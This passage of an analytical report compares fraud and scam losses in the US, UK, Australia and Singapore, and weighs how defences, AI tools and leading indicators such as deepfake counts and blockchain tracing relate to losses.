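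The pattern changed in 2025, when the number of complaints rose 52% and the average loss fell 14%. Cheaper conversations with victims should produce both changes, but so would greater publicity if it led more victims of small scams to complain.

Reported losses to tech support scams grew for even longer, from $7.8 million in 2016 to $807 million in 2022 and $2.1 billion in 2025, an average of 87% a year. The category had widened by 2021 to include criminals posing as support staff for banks, utilities and cryptocurrency exchanges as well as computer firms, but that change is too small to explain a 270-fold increase.

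BEC differs from these two scams in how the money moves and who can stop it. A company can require a second signature, and its bank can often recall a transfer. A private saver usually has no one else who must approve a payment. In 2025, 72% of the payments that investment scam victims reported were in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse.

### Card fraud, tax refunds and ransomware

Fraud losses on British bank cards tripled from about £135 million in 1998 to £411 million in 2001, an increase of 45% a year, according to the banks' figures. Much of this came from criminals copying a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit. British banks introduced chip cards with a PIN, which are far harder to copy, and from 2006 shops generally required the PIN.

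Losses still climbed to £610 million in 2008. Thieves used stolen card numbers online or by phone, where the chip isn't used, and used copied British cards in countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe. Better online checks and wider use of chips abroad then helped cut losses to £341 million in 2011. By 2018, as online shopping grew, losses had risen to £671 million.

The United States moved to chip cards later, and new liability rules for shops took effect in October 2015. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose 6% in 2016, as chip use spread (own calculation).

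The fall in tax refund fraud lasted longer. Criminals used stolen identities to file tax returns and collect other people's refunds. The US Internal Revenue Service identified about 250,000 identity-theft incidents in 2010 and almost 642,000 in the first nine months of 2012. It estimated that it paid out $5.8 billion in such refunds in 2013 and at least $1.6 billion in 2016. It used different methods for the two estimates, but the number of taxpayers reporting identity theft also fell by about 70% between 2015 and 2018.

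The IRS had an advantage that banks and companies lack, because every fraudulent refund had to come from the IRS itself. It filtered returns more strictly, limited the number of refunds it would pay into one account, and shared warnings with states and tax software firms. The requests for W-2 forms in 2016 were probably a response to the stricter filtering, since real wage data makes a fraudulent return more convincing. From 2017, employers had to submit wage data earlier so that the IRS could check a return before paying.

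Ransomware is extortion, not fraud, but it is a useful comparison because the criminals also need a way to collect. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $2.3 million in 2017 to $49 million in 2021, then fell to $34 million in 2022 and were $32 million in 2025. The FBI considers these figures artificially low because some victims report no loss. Chainalysis estimated that payments rose from about $220 million in 2019 to $1.25 billion in 2023, then fell by about a third in 2024. Police action against the largest gangs and more victims refusing to pay probably both contributed to that fall. The two series differ widely in level and peak in different years, but both show a fast rise followed by wide swings.

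### What the waves have in common

The table defines the fast phase as the run of years in which losses grew by about 30% or more. For refund fraud, it uses incident counts, and its dates are approximate.

| Wave | First sign | Fast phase | Growth per year in that phase | What followed | Likely brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | 2010 | 2015–2019 | 59% to 64% | Near plateau, 6% a year from 2021 | Scarce accounts, staff checks |
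| Investment scams | Long established | 2019–2025, unfinished | 84% | No plateau yet | None visible |
| Tech support scams | In IC3's figures from 2016 | 2016–2022 | 117% | 38% a year to 2025 | None visible |
| British card fraud | Long established | 1998–2001 | 45% | Peak in 2008, fall, new high by 2018 | Chips, then online checks |
| US refund fraud | Late 2000s | About 2010–2013 | At least 60% | Fall of about 70% by 2016 | Checks by the only payer |
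| Ransomware (IC3) | In IC3's figures before 2015 | 2017–2021 | 114% | Swings without clear growth | Police action, refusal to pay |

Fast growth usually lasted three to six years. After that, only refund fraud shrank for good. The others plateaued at a high level, fluctuated, or declined and then grew again once criminals found a way round the defence.

These six famous waves are a poor guide to what a new fraud will do, because only waves that became large get a history. A fairer test starts from a list drawn up before the outcome was known. The FBI's 2015 report lists losses by crime type, and 13 of the fraud types also appear in the FBI's 2025 figures under the same or a similar name. The multiples are my own calculations.

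| Crime type | 2015, $ million | 2025, $ million | 2015–2019 multiple | 2019–2025 multiple | Ten-year multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 119 | 8,649 | 1.9 | 38.9 | 72.6 |
| Government impersonation | 12 | 798 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 66.0 |
| BEC | 246 | 3,047 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 12.4 |
| Employment | 34 | 363 | 1.3 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Lottery and sweepstakes | 19 | 194 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Card fraud | 42 | 283 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
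| Real estate | 41 | 275 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Charity | 1.3 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Romance | 203 | 929 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 121 | 503 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Identity theft | 57 | 186 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Advance fee | 51 | 156 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Overpayment | 49 | 23 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Reported losses from the median fraud type grew 6.6-fold in ten years, or 21% a year, and those from the middle seven types grew between 4-fold and 11-fold. Only investment scams and government impersonation grew more than 38% a year over the decade, the rate at which IC3's total grew from 2020 to 2025. All these multiples probably overstate the growth in actual losses, because the number of complaints to IC3 rose 3.5-fold over the decade.

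Fast growth was also a weak predictor of further fast growth. Of the three types that grew most from 2015 to 2019 (government impersonation, BEC and real estate fraud), only government impersonation was among the top three afterwards. The other two fastest-growing types after 2019 were investment and employment scams, which had both less than doubled in the previous four years.

IC3's total also had long periods of little growth, and was about $1 billion in both 2010 and 2015. It grew about 6-fold from 2005 to 2015, 4-fold from 2010 to 2020 and almost 20-fold from 2015 to 2025 (own calculations). The latest decade's growth was therefore exceptional, though the record is short.

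### Do new frauds replace old ones?

If new methods mostly replace old ones, a forecaster who adds AI-enabled losses to today's total will overestimate future losses. Outright replacement is rare in IC3's figures. Of the 13 types, only overpayment scams caused smaller losses in 2025 than in 2015, partly because the 2015 category included the "Nigerian letter" scam, which promises a share of a fortune in return for fees. Reported losses from identity theft and advance fee fraud grew more slowly than the number of complaints, so actual losses may have fallen.

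One type of fraud more often replaces another within a single payment system. Online card fraud replaced counterfeit card fraud, and BEC gangs moved from supplier invoices to house purchases and payrolls. Criminals kept their skills and ways of moving money, and changed whichever step defenders had blocked.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) compared costs with the team's own estimates from seven years earlier and found the overall burden surprisingly stable. Over that period, phones replaced computers for many people and business email compromise appeared. Payment fraud more than doubled in value, but the payment system grew even faster, so fraud took a slightly smaller share of each pound or dollar spent. The paper put the cost of payment fraud and similar offences at tens of dollars per person per year, about the same order of magnitude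 as before.

That finding may no longer hold. The range of $45 billion to $140 billion for actual American losses in 2024, derived earlier from FTC figures, is about $130 to $410 per resident (own calculation). The two estimates count different crimes, so the gap between them does not measure growth. But most of the boom in investment scams came after 2019, and their victims lose savings. Savings are far larger than the card spending that payment fraud targets, so even if payment fraud remains a stable share of payments, that does not limit investment scam losses.

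### What the FBI expected

Each FBI annual report from 2015 to 2019 has a section of "hot topics", and together these sections form an informal record of forecasts. Over those years the FBI chose BEC, ransomware, tech support fraud, extortion, payroll diversion and fraud against older people. BEC and tech support fraud later exceeded $2 billion a year in losses. Extortion losses rose only from $107 million in 2019 to $122 million in 2025, and ransomware losses never reached $50 million in the years quoted here. Investment fraud, which became the largest category, was not among the hot topics.

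The list of 13 types has its own selection problem because it omits types that the FBI later dropped or added. Auction fraud and misrepresentation, each with losses of $18 million to $19 million in 2015, no longer have their own categories, probably because analysts now file those complaints under other headings. Tech support fraud had no category in 2015. Counting tech support fraud as a type that grew by more than 38% a year for about a decade, and the other two as types that didn't, brings the total to three of 16.

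## How losses moved in other countries as defences changed

Staff checks and frozen bank accounts probably slowed business email compromise (BEC) in the United States, but we can't tell from one country's record what would have happened without them. Comparing countries is a better test, because criminals can use the same chatbots and cloned voices against victims in London, Sydney or Singapore, while banks, phone companies and police protect those victims to different degrees. Between 2022 and 2025, losses reported to IC3 doubled, British losses rose 6% and Australian losses fell 30%. If AI alone set the path of losses, they should have risen at about the same rate everywhere after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

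### What each country counts

The British figures in the table come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, except for the latest half-year, which comes from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Australia's totals for 2022 and 2023 come from Pickr's *Australian scam losses hit over $2 billion in 2025*, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Bernama's *Australian scam losses rise 7.8 pct in 2025* (2026). The Singapore figures cover only January to June of each year and come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

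| Year | UK unauthorised, £ million | UK APP, £ million | UK total, £ million | Australia, A$ billion | Singapore, first half only, S$ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 783.8 | 420.7 | 1,204.6 | – | – |
| 2021 | 730.4 | 583.2 | 1,313.6 | – | – |
| 2022 | 726.9 | 485.2 | 1,212.1 | 3.1 | 342.1 |
| 2023 | 708.7 | 459.7 | 1,168.4 | 2.7 | 309.4 |
| 2024 | 744.2 | 484.0 | 1,228.2 | 2.03 | 522.4 |
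| 2025 | 703.4 | 576.4 | 1,279.8 | 2.18 | 500.2 |
| First half of 2026 | 343.5 | 316.0 | 659.5 | – | 410.6 |

These totals can't be used to rank the countries. Full-year losses in 2025 were roughly $25 per resident in Britain, $50 in Australia and $115 in Singapore (own calculations), but part of the gap comes from differences in what each body counts. UK Finance counts frauds that its member banks and card issuers have confirmed, so it leaves out losses by victims who never told their bank or who paid with cryptocurrency they already owned. Card fraud makes up almost half of its total. Australia's figure combines scam reports made to five organisations, listed in the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. Singapore's covers scams reported to the police.

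Each series is a better guide to the direction of losses than to their level, because a constant reporting rate cancels out of the growth rate, as it does in the American figures. Changes in method and late revisions distort the growth rate, and revisions matter a great deal in Singapore.

### Britain's losses shifted from one kind of scam to another

British losses rose 4% in 2025, to £1.28 billion. Consumer prices had risen about 14% since 2022, so in constant pounds the total was about 7% lower than three years earlier (own calculation). All of the increase came from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where losses rose 19% to £576 million, just below their 2021 peak.

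APP losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, but the increase came in the middle of 2025 and losses have been level since. The 22% rise implies losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025, and therefore about £317 million in the second half of that year (own calculations).

Banks have contained unauthorised fraud better, stopping 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take in 2025. Cases rose 31% between 2020 and 2025, but losses fell 10%. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss, which for card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. However, criminals now trick customers into reading out the codes.

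UK Finance divides APP fraud into two groups of scams. In one, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor or a tax office, and the criminal diverts the money. In the other, the victim means to pay the criminal, because the seller, investment, lover or prize seems real.

| Year | Diverted payments, £ million | Payments the victim meant to make to the criminal, £ million |
|---|---|---|
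| 2020 | 220 | 201 |
| 2021 | 284 | 299 |
| 2022 | 241 | 245 |
| 2023 | 198 | 262 |
| 2024 | 160 | 324 |
| 2025 | 139 | 437 |

We calculated the totals in this table from UK Finance's eight scam types. Diverted payments have halved since 2021. Banks' tools suit this kind of scam because British banks check whether the name the customer types matches the name on the account, and a fake solicitor's account often fails that check. In an investment scam, a saver who believes in the trading platform is likely to pay despite any warning, and the first payments tend to be small and look normal.

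Part of the rise on the right comes from earlier payments, because UK Finance records a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, which can be years later for investment and romance scams.

### The reimbursement rule of October 2024

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Receiving banks had not been liable before, so the rule gave them a new reason to look for criminals' accounts among their customers. If a shortage of such accounts limits fraud, as Florêncio and Herley argued, losses should have fallen.

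*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that monthly losses were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, after allowing for the usual summer peak. That is a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116. Frontier Economics wrote the evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, using data from 19 firms that handle 95% of transfers over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant payments.

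The 19% rise in UK Finance's figures doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two sources use different dates. Frontier assigns each scam to the month the victim paid, and counts only scams that victims reported within six months, so recent months are comparable with earlier ones. UK Finance assigns the loss to the date the bank closed the claim.

UK Finance (2026) objected that Frontier's method undercounts slow scams. The gap is serious for investment scams, the costliest type, and Frontier acknowledges it. In 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, victims took an average of 18 months to report the scam. If that is typical, the claims banks closed in spring 2026 were for payments made around October 2024, when the rule began, so UK Finance's figures won't show much of the rule's effect on investment scams until 2027.

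The pattern across firms is the best evidence that the rule helped. Before the rule, some firms received far more scam money than others relative to their total transfers. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%, and some of those didn't cut them at all. Luck is unlikely to explain falls of more than half at all five of the worst firms, although a firm does tend to improve after an unusually bad year whatever it does.

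The timing is weaker evidence that the rule reduced losses. Losses had already fallen 18% in the first half of 2024, before the rule began, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. Banks had known the final terms since December 2023, and Frontier assumes that some acted early, but the early fall could also have had another cause. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole saving to the policy, whereas Frontier concludes only that the rule was at least partly responsible.

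Some of the fraud also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier estimates that consumers' losses through international transfers, which had been stable since 2020, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase is about half the £73 million saving, though Frontier measures the two over different periods. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Frontier's total already includes many of these payments, so losses from other domestic scams probably fell by more than £73 million.

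Losses from domestic transfers fell while those from international transfers rose. Displacement explains this contrast better than AI does, because criminals can use AI just as easily to request a domestic transfer. The consumer group Which? sees the growth in international transfers as a sign of more sophisticated AI-driven scams, and AI may have helped. The contrast also supports the argument that criminals' ability to move money limits how much they steal, since losses fell where banks policed the receiving accounts and rose where the money went abroad or into cryptocurrency.

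### Australia's losses fell before its new law took effect

Australian losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.03 billion in 2024. They started falling around the time the National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings together scam data from government and industry, opened on 1 July 2023. The steepest fall, 26%, came in 2024, the centre's first full year.

The government's larger measure, the Scams Prevention Framework, can't have caused this. Parliament passed the framework, which places anti-scam duties on industry, in February 2025, but in March 2026 the Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction* described it as still "gathering dust".

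Australian scam losses rose 7.8% to A$2.18 billion in 2025, as scammers changed how they reached people. Scam contacts by text message fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. The centre had passed thousands of phone numbers and hundreds of sender names to phone companies, which probably contributed to the fall. Losses in scams that began online rose 21% over the same year. CHOICE warns in *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply* that criminals are moving towards online channels the new framework doesn't cover.

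Investment scams don't account for the higher losses in 2025, although CHOICE, a consumer group, also blames them. Investment losses fell from A$945 million in 2024 (AFIA's *NASC*) to A$837.7 million in 2025 (Capital Brief's *Australians reported nearly $2.2b in scam losses in 2025*), while losses to all other scams rose by about 24% (own calculation).

### Singapore's falls are real but smaller than the headlines

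Scam losses in Singapore multiplied before generative AI was widely available. The Star's *Singaporeans lose S$82mil through top 10 scams in first half of 2020* (2020) reported that victims of the ten most common scams lost S$82 million in the first half of 2020, twice as much as a year earlier. In the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, losses from all scams were S$342 million. Losses fell slightly in 2023, rose 69% in 2024 and have been falling since.

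Scam losses in Singapore fell from S$1.11 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to Malay Mail (2026). Cases fell 27.6%, the first decline since the police began reporting scams as a separate category in 2023 (The Online Citizen, *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease*, 2026).

The police credit a long list of measures, but most of those with a date came after the decline had begun.

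| Date | Measure in Singapore |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | First codes of practice for large online services |
| February 2026 | Limit of ten postpaid SIM cards per person |
| April 2026 | Restrictions on registering new cryptocurrency accounts |
| June 2026 | Banks drop the nicknames that let scammers disguise themselves in a payment app |
| July 2026 | Passkeys for the national login system, and a new police Cyber Command |
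| August 2026 | Stricter codes of practice for online services |

Only the 2024 codes were in force when losses first fell. The police also disrupt phone lines and websites, and shut off 47,500 mobile lines in the first half of 2026, but they do this continuously, so it is hard to link to the point when losses began to fall. The Singapore Police Force says that "multiple factors" have contributed.

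The size of the fall in Singapore's losses is uncertain because the police revise their figures upwards. They first put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million, then raised the figure to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). The figure for the first half of 2025 has since risen from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million.

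The reported 17.9% fall in Singapore's losses in the first half of 2026 compares a first estimate for 2026, S$410.6 million, with a revised figure for 2025. Comparing first estimates for both years gives a fall of 10%. If the police eventually raise the 2026 figure as much as they raised the 2024 one, the fall will become an 11% increase (own calculations). Case numbers are much more reliable. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) reported 19,665 cases for the first half of 2025, which the police later revised only to 19,644. Cases in the first half of 2026 were 37% lower than two years earlier.

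Freezing stolen money works better for some payments than others. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police froze S$8 million in cryptocurrency, equal to 12% of cryptocurrency losses in that period. They froze money in bank accounts equal to 26% of all other losses (own calculations).

### Could something other than defences explain the falls?

A drop in the reporting rate could explain lower reported losses, but the British rule should have raised that rate, because victims can now expect a refund. Frontier found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so it may not have changed reporting much. In Australia, the number of reports fell 18% in 2024 and the average loss per report fell about 10%. Reporting alone could explain that year's fall in losses only if the reporting rate had dropped by a quarter, which is possible but unlikely just after the government had opened a national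 anti-scam centre.

Changes in cryptocurrency prices don't match changes in fraud losses well. Bitcoin lost almost two-thirds of its value in 2022, then more than doubled in 2023 and again in 2024. Australian losses didn't grow in those two years, though they should have if rising prices drew victims into fake investments. Singapore's losses did jump in 2024, and lower coin prices may have contributed to the 43% fall in its cryptocurrency losses in the first half of 2026. But its other losses also fell 10% over the same period (own calculation), so prices can't be the whole explanation.

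Scammers may also have moved to easier countries, though this would be hard to see in a large country's figures. Australian losses fell by about US$0.7 billion between 2022 and 2024, while losses reported to IC3 rose by $6.3 billion. Even if scammers had taken that entire US$0.7 billion from Americans instead, it would explain only 11% of the American rise (own calculation). Displacement therefore can't account for the American boom, but it could account for much of the Australian fall. If it does, a country's defences work partly by making it harder to scam than other countries, and the benefit would shrink if every country adopted the same defences.

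There is no reliable world total to help settle this. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells anti-fraud software to banks, estimated consumer losses in 2025 at £430 billion, or about $570 billion, according to a foreword to UK Finance's report. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which surveys the public in many countries, put the figure at S$1.26 trillion, or roughly $1 trillion, according to *Singapore Police Launch Cyber Command to Combat Scams and Cybercrime*, from the news aggregator ThreatCluster.

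Victim surveys include people who never reported the fraud to anyone, but their estimates of losses are unreliable. If a survey interviews 1,000 people in a country of 50 million adults, each answer represents 50,000 people, so one respondent who says they lost $50,000 adds $2.5 billion to the national estimate. A few such answers, or a few people who exaggerate or misremember, can hide a real change from one year to the next.

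### How far AI alone sets the path

The table gives losses in 2025 as a multiple of losses in 2022, the last year before criminals could make much use of chatbots. Losses are measured in each country's own currency and are not adjusted for inflation (own calculations).

| Series | Multiple, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States, IC3 | 2.0 |
| Singapore, first half of each year | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom, APP fraud | 1.2 |
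| United Kingdom, all payment fraud | 1.1 |
| Australia | 0.7 |

Canada falls in the middle, with losses recorded by its Anti-Fraud Centre rising by a fifth, from about C$530 million in 2022 to C$640 million in 2024. Losses grew fastest in the United States. Of these countries, it also comes closest to having weak controls, since American banks often have no duty to refund a customer who authorised the payment.

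The American multiple is nearly three times the Australian one. If AI caused at most 38% of American losses, as estimated earlier, it multiplied them by no more than 1.6. The differences between the two countries have therefore affected losses more since 2022 than AI has, even on a high estimate of its effect. Differences in defences probably explain much of the gap, although the countries also differ in wealth, payment habits and how victims report fraud. The comparison can't show that AI's effect is small, because AI may have raised losses by a similar percentage everywhere, and Australia's losses might have fallen further without it.

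Scams in which the criminal impersonates someone the victim trusts are a closer test, because cloned voices and faked video should help them most. In Britain, losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell from £13.4 million in 2022 to £5.6 million in 2025, and losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £109.8 million to £55.5 million. In Singapore, "fake friend" calls, where a stranger claims to be someone the victim knows, fell sharply in 2025, and cases fell again in early 2026. Voice and video synthesis tools improved throughout this period, so defences or public awareness must have outweighed any help the tools gave criminals.

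Singapore's losses to business email compromise nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, to S$57.3 million, and the police say some of these criminals used digital manipulation. There were only 262 cases, so a few large thefts could explain the rise. Romance and investment scams, in which a chatbot can help keep up a conversation for weeks, took record sums in Britain in 2025. But losses to investment scams fell that year in Australia, where criminals had the same chatbots.

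Scam attempts may be rising much faster than losses. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, recorded 62% more attempts in 2025 across nine British financial institutions. APP fraud cases in Britain rose 7% that year, and losses rose 19%. Better detection would also make BioCatch count more attempts, but the gap is what we would expect if AI let criminals approach many more people while banks and wary customers stopped most of the extra scams.

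## Which early indicators of fraud losses can be trusted

Scam attempts rose 62% in 2025, but losses rose far less, so a British bank that forecast losses from attempts would have overestimated the increase.

Forecasters want leading indicators because loss totals are published late. The FBI released IC3's 2025 figures on 6 April 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), so a complaint filed in January 2025 took 15 months to reach the published total.

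A trustworthy indicator has to pass five tests. It should move before losses do. Its definition should stay the same, because otherwise a change in counting looks like a change in crime. Its publisher should have no product to sell. It should measure money, since a few large losses make up most of the total. It should have predicted losses in years that were not used to choose it.

The prediction test matters because it is easy to find a measure that fits the past. Between 2022 and 2025, growth in investment scam losses was within 10 percentage points, on average, of the previous year's growth in the number of complaints. Assuming that losses would repeat their own growth of the year before gave an average error of 78 points. But using complaint growth to forecast losses from business email compromise (BEC) from 2017 to 2025 gave an average error of 21 points, hardly better than the 23 points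 from repeating the previous year's loss growth (own calculations).

Publishers of fraud indicators rarely provide this kind of test. For most of the measures below, the best available check is a rough comparison with the loss figures already given.

### Phishing complaints and unwanted calls

In 2025 IC3 logged 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's address or number), with losses of $216 million. It logged 72,984 complaints about investment scams, with losses of $8.6 billion. The average loss per complaint was about 105 times as large for investment scams.

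If phishing complaints rose 10% and nothing else changed, total complaints would rise 1.9% and total losses 0.1%. If investment complaints rose 10% instead, total complaints would rise only 0.7%, but losses would rise 4.1% (own calculations). The number of complaints can therefore grow faster in a year when losses grow more slowly.

The trend in phishing complaints has also been a misleading indicator of losses. According to FBI figures, phishing complaints fell 36% between 2023 and 2025, while losses from all internet crime rose 67%. Phishing losses alone rose from $19 million to $216 million over the same period.

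Phishing may still come before many losses. If a phishing email lets a criminal into a company's email account and the company later pays a false invoice, analysts will probably file the loss under BEC, because each complaint gets only one crime type. The complaint count can't show that phishing led to the loss.

Complaints about unwanted calls are a worse guide. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that they fell about 48% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, from roughly five million to about 2.6 million. Over the same period, losses reported to Consumer Sentinel rose from about $6 billion to $15.9 billion. Call complaints and losses both rose in 2025, but one year of agreement doesn't make up for the earlier divergence.

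Scammers moved to other channels. Reported losses to social media scams were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020 (FTC, *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*). The FTC also reports that text messages are now the contact method people mention most often in fraud reports, while social media accounts for the largest losses. Any indicator tied to a single channel will fail when criminals leave that channel.

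### Deepfake counts from identity-check companies

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges pay companies such as Entrust and Sumsub to check customers' identities, often by comparing an ID document with a selfie or short video. These companies publish counts of the fakes they catch. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* says that deepfake detections rose 165% in the year to August 2026, to an average of one every three minutes.

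One deepfake attack every three minutes is about 175,000 a year. Growth of 165% implies about 66,000 in 2025, or one every eight minutes. But Biometric Update's *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes, Entrust report warns* gives Entrust's 2024 rate as one every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. Either attacks fell by more than a third in 2025 and then nearly tripled, or Entrust changed what it counts. Measured from 2024, the rise is 67% in two years (own calculations).

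The base is also tiny. Entrust ran more than a billion checks in the year to September 2025, so 66,000 deepfakes would be fewer than one check in 15,000. Entrust acknowledges in its report for that year that the data may not represent the wider market.

Entrust's own growth explains part of the rise. In an injection attack, a criminal bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or faked video into the checking software. Entrust reports that the number of these attacks rose 224% but their rate rose only 40%. If both figures cover the same checks, the number of checks grew about 2.3-fold and deepfakes per check rose about 15% (own calculations).

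Other spikes in the same data have reversed. Digital forgeries (genuine or template documents altered on a computer) rose 244% in 2024 and made up 57% of document fraud. By 2026 their share had fallen to 28%, and the overall rate of document fraud was the lowest in the report's eight-year history.

Sumsub (2025) announced a 180% rise in "sophisticated" fraud, meaning attempts with several steps. That figure measures their share of all fraud attempts, which rose from 10% to 28% while the overall fraud rate fell from 2.6% to 2.2%. The rate of sophisticated attempts therefore rose about 137% (own calculation). A regional Sumsub release lists a 2,100% rise in deepfakes in the Maldives, which could reflect an increase from one case to 22.

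Sumsub's fraud indicators moved in the opposite direction from losses in both Singapore and North America. In Singapore, Sumsub reported 158% more deepfakes in 2025, while scam losses fell 18%. In North America, its overall identity fraud rate fell 5.5%, while losses reported to IC3 rose 26%.

Rival companies don't agree about growth either. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports that Shufti, another identity-check company, expected a 495% rise in 2026, three times the rise Entrust found over a largely overlapping period.

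The counts appear quickly. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) came out on 18 November 2025, less than two months after its data ended. But the counts cover the fakes that companies stop. They could be useful if they covered the ones that get through, because criminals use falsely verified accounts to move stolen money, and a shortage of such accounts may limit losses.

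### AI complaints and criminal markets

The FBI's figure for losses in complaints that mention AI measures money, and the FBI has no commercial interest in it. But the FBI publishes the figure on the same day as total losses, which include it, so it gives no early warning. With only one year of data, it also can't show a trend.

Offers on criminal markets should change before losses do, because a gang has to obtain a tool before using it. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing software, scored AI use in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100. That implies a score of about 39 a year earlier. Forecasters can't convert the 15-point rise into dollars without knowing how much each point adds to losses, and TRM Labs designed the scale itself. The 600% rise in deepfake mentions that the UN measured in 2024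 has the same weakness.

Prices would be better indicators than counts. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, a deepfake for getting past an identity check costs about $20 and takes 30 minutes. It beats standard "liveness" checks, which try to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera, 58% of the time, so each success costs about $34 (own calculation). A regular series of such prices, unlike a single one, could show when accounts were becoming easier to open, but a fall could mean either that supply had grown or that demand had fallen.

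### Payments to scam wallets

A blockchain is a public record of every payment in a cryptocurrency. Investigators can see money reach a scammer's wallet as soon as the victim sends it, which may be months before the victim realises and complains. No other indicator here measures the money lost so early. The difficulty is knowing which wallets belong to scammers.

In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei started with 4,512 addresses on the Ethereum blockchain to which scammers had directed victims of romance-baiting. They followed the money through about five transfers, stopping at any address with more than 2,000 transactions because it probably belonged to a business.

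Where the trail reached a cryptocurrency exchange, they kept only the deposit accounts that had received more than $100,000, reasoning that scammers rarely send a victim that much. They then added other large accounts that the same senders had paid, and totaled the deposits into all of them.

Griffin and Mei's estimate of cryptocurrency flows through accounts linked to scammers averaged $27.8 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. Stricter and looser tracing rules gave $16.9 billion and $33.8 billion. Victims' losses could be higher or lower than these flows. The method double-counts coins that a gang moves from one exchange to another, and the accounts may also receive money from other crimes. But the method misses gangs whose wallets nobody reported, and the total leaves out Tron, a blockchain that scammers also use. Griffin and Mei think an undercount is more likely. Griffin owns a firm that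 does cryptocurrency investigations and recovery, so even this academic estimate has a commercial connection.

They also give a narrower figure of $5.6 billion a year, for payments under $500,000 sent from five exchanges popular with Western customers. They consider it a lower bound on what those customers lost. It is about 1.8 times the average annual investment losses reported to IC3 in the same years (own calculation), although the $5.6 billion includes losses by some European victims.

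The study has a serious flaw as a leading indicator because its figures for the latest months, which a forecaster most needs, look too low. The blockchain records a payment at once, but investigators learn that a wallet belongs to a scammer only after someone reports it. Griffin and Mei first used data that ended in October 2023, and flows seemed to be falling by July of that year. When they added addresses collected after December 2023, the figures for the second half of 2023 rose substantially.

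Tracing companies face the same problem. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised its estimate of all criminal cryptocurrency receipts in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. For scams alone, PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reports that Chainalysis raised its 2024 estimate from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, and that its 2025 estimate was at least $14 billion and could exceed $17 billion.

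The 17% growth in that headline compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Comparing first estimates for both years gives 41%, and comparing the $12 billion with the $17 billion that Chainalysis expects its estimate to reach gives the same result to within a point (own calculations). Burns Koven already used the $17 billion figure when addressing the Senate that January. Estimates also differ between companies. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* puts payments to fraud schemes in 2025 at about $35 billion, twice the higher Chainalysis figure.

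A few wallet addresses can largely determine an estimate of scam losses. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) found that two of 1,583 reported addresses had received 68% of the $629 million total. *Clean Up the Mess* (2024) excluded four addresses with more than $1 billion each because they appeared to belong to exchanges. Including them would have raised the total from $510 million, received by the remaining 1,657 addresses, to more than $4.5 billion.

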